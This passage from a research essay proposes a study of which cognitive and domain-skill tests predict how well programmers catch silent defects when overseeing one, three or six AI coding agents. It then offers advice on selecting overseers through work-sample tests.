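| Ability | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Attention control | Antisaccade and Flanker Squared |
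| Working memory capacity | Operation Span and Symmetry Span |
| Sustained attention | A 12-minute vigilance test |
| Reasoning | Number series and pattern problems |
| Processing speed | Digit comparison |
| Domain skill | Two tests of predicting what short programs will do |

The domain tests shouldn't involve finding defects in code. That is nearly the same task as the oversight, so the tests would predict oversight performance well whether or not programming knowledge was the reason. A speed test is necessary because working fast also raises scores on Flanker Squared.

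Each programmer would then complete six sessions of about 100 minutes, two each with one, three and six agents, in varying order. Each session would include 20 pieces of code to review, four with a silent defect copied from real agents' mistakes. Some agents would also stall or ask a question at set times. Because the agents' output would be recorded, everyone would face the same defects, but people couldn't redirect the agents as they can at work.

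The total amount of code should be the same however many agents produce it. Otherwise, people with six agents would have less time for each piece and might miss more defects because they were rushed rather than because they had to switch between agents. A later study could let the amount of code grow with the number of agents, as it often would in practice. Each defect should also appear equally often with one, three and six agents, because the defects in the coding experiment differed greatly in difficulty.

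Six sessions would give each person 24 silent defects, compared with two in the coding experiment. If people's true hit rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the reliability of the observed hit rate would rise from about .17 to .71. A perfectly reliable test that correlates .50 with true hit rates would then correlate about .42 with observed hit rates, instead of .21. The sessions and tests would take about 3,500 hours of programmers' time, which may be why nobody has run such a study.

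The researchers should score sensitivity (d′) and the threshold for intervening (c) separately. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which studied people comparing pairs of faces with an AI's help, found that wrong AI predictions lowered people's sensitivity and usually shifted their bias. If attention control predicted only c, telling people when to intervene might work as well as selecting people for attention control. The researchers should also score how long stalled agents wait separately, because it measures noticing rather than judgement.

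The researchers would develop a prediction formula with 200 of the programmers and apply it unchanged to the other 100, ideally at different companies. Half of the programmers could also check spreadsheets prepared by an agent and take a test of spreadsheet knowledge. This would show whether a test predicts oversight in general or only code review.

| Comparison | Result favouring transfer | Result favouring domain skill |
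|---|---|---|
| Silent defects caught | Attention control improves the prediction after domain skill and reasoning | Domain skill improves the prediction after attention control and reasoning, but not the reverse |
| One agent and six agents | Attention control predicts better with six | Domain skill is the best predictor with both |
| End of a session | The vigilance test predicts who still catches defects | The vigilance test predicts nothing further |
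| Code and spreadsheets | Attention control predicts performance on both | Each knowledge test predicts performance only on its own material |

A mixed result seems most likely. Attention control might predict how long a person leaves stalled agents waiting, while domain skill predicts whether they catch defects that raise no error. An employer could then buy alerting software to reduce the waiting and choose people mainly for their domain knowledge.

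### Choosing overseers in the meantime

An organisation that has to choose overseers now can justify requiring them to know the subject, because they have to judge whether the agents' work is right. It can also justify testing candidates on a sample of the real task. For example, it could show them pieces of its agents' past work, some correct and some with mistakes that reviewers later found, and ask which they would accept and why.

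The Turkish study gives some support for testing people on realistic work. Mizrak and colleagues also gave the employees six separate decision problems. Tests of reasoning, cognitive reflection, working memory and speed explained 7.5% of the variance in scores on these problems. The 24 AI scenarios explained another 10.3% after the researchers accounted for those tests and several questionnaires, and 8.7% after they also accounted for attention control. This doesn't prove that a work sample predicts job performance, because people completed everything in one session and the two sets of problems were similar. The researchers advise against using their scenarios for hiring until there is much more evidence.

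An employer's own sample would be closer to the job, but its scores would still be noisy. With ten defects, a gap of two or three between candidates could easily be due to chance. Thirty pieces, ten of them faulty, would take two and a half hours at five minutes each, so a sample this long suits a shortlist better than a first screening. It should include plenty of correct work, and the employer should count wrongly rejected pieces as well as missed defects.

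The sample could also include more work than candidates have time to check fully. The employer would then see whether they focus on the riskiest pieces or start redoing the agent's work from scratch, as many of the domain experts did with the students' tests.

Candidates may use an AI system to find the defects. Mizrak and colleagues excluded 17 people for using outside AI assistance, even though their scores had no consequences. If overseers will have such tools on the job, it makes sense to allow them in the test and choose the defects accordingly. Otherwise, the test needs supervision. The employer should also replace the pieces regularly, since applicants will share them.

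Rejecting someone because of an attention test is harder to justify when nobody has tested whether it predicts how well people oversee several agents. An organisation with many overseers could give the tests to new hires, leave the scores out of any decisions about them, and later compare the scores with the number of defects each person catches. Adding known defects to routine work would make that comparison fairer, as long as staff know about the practice and someone removes any added defects they miss before the work goes out.
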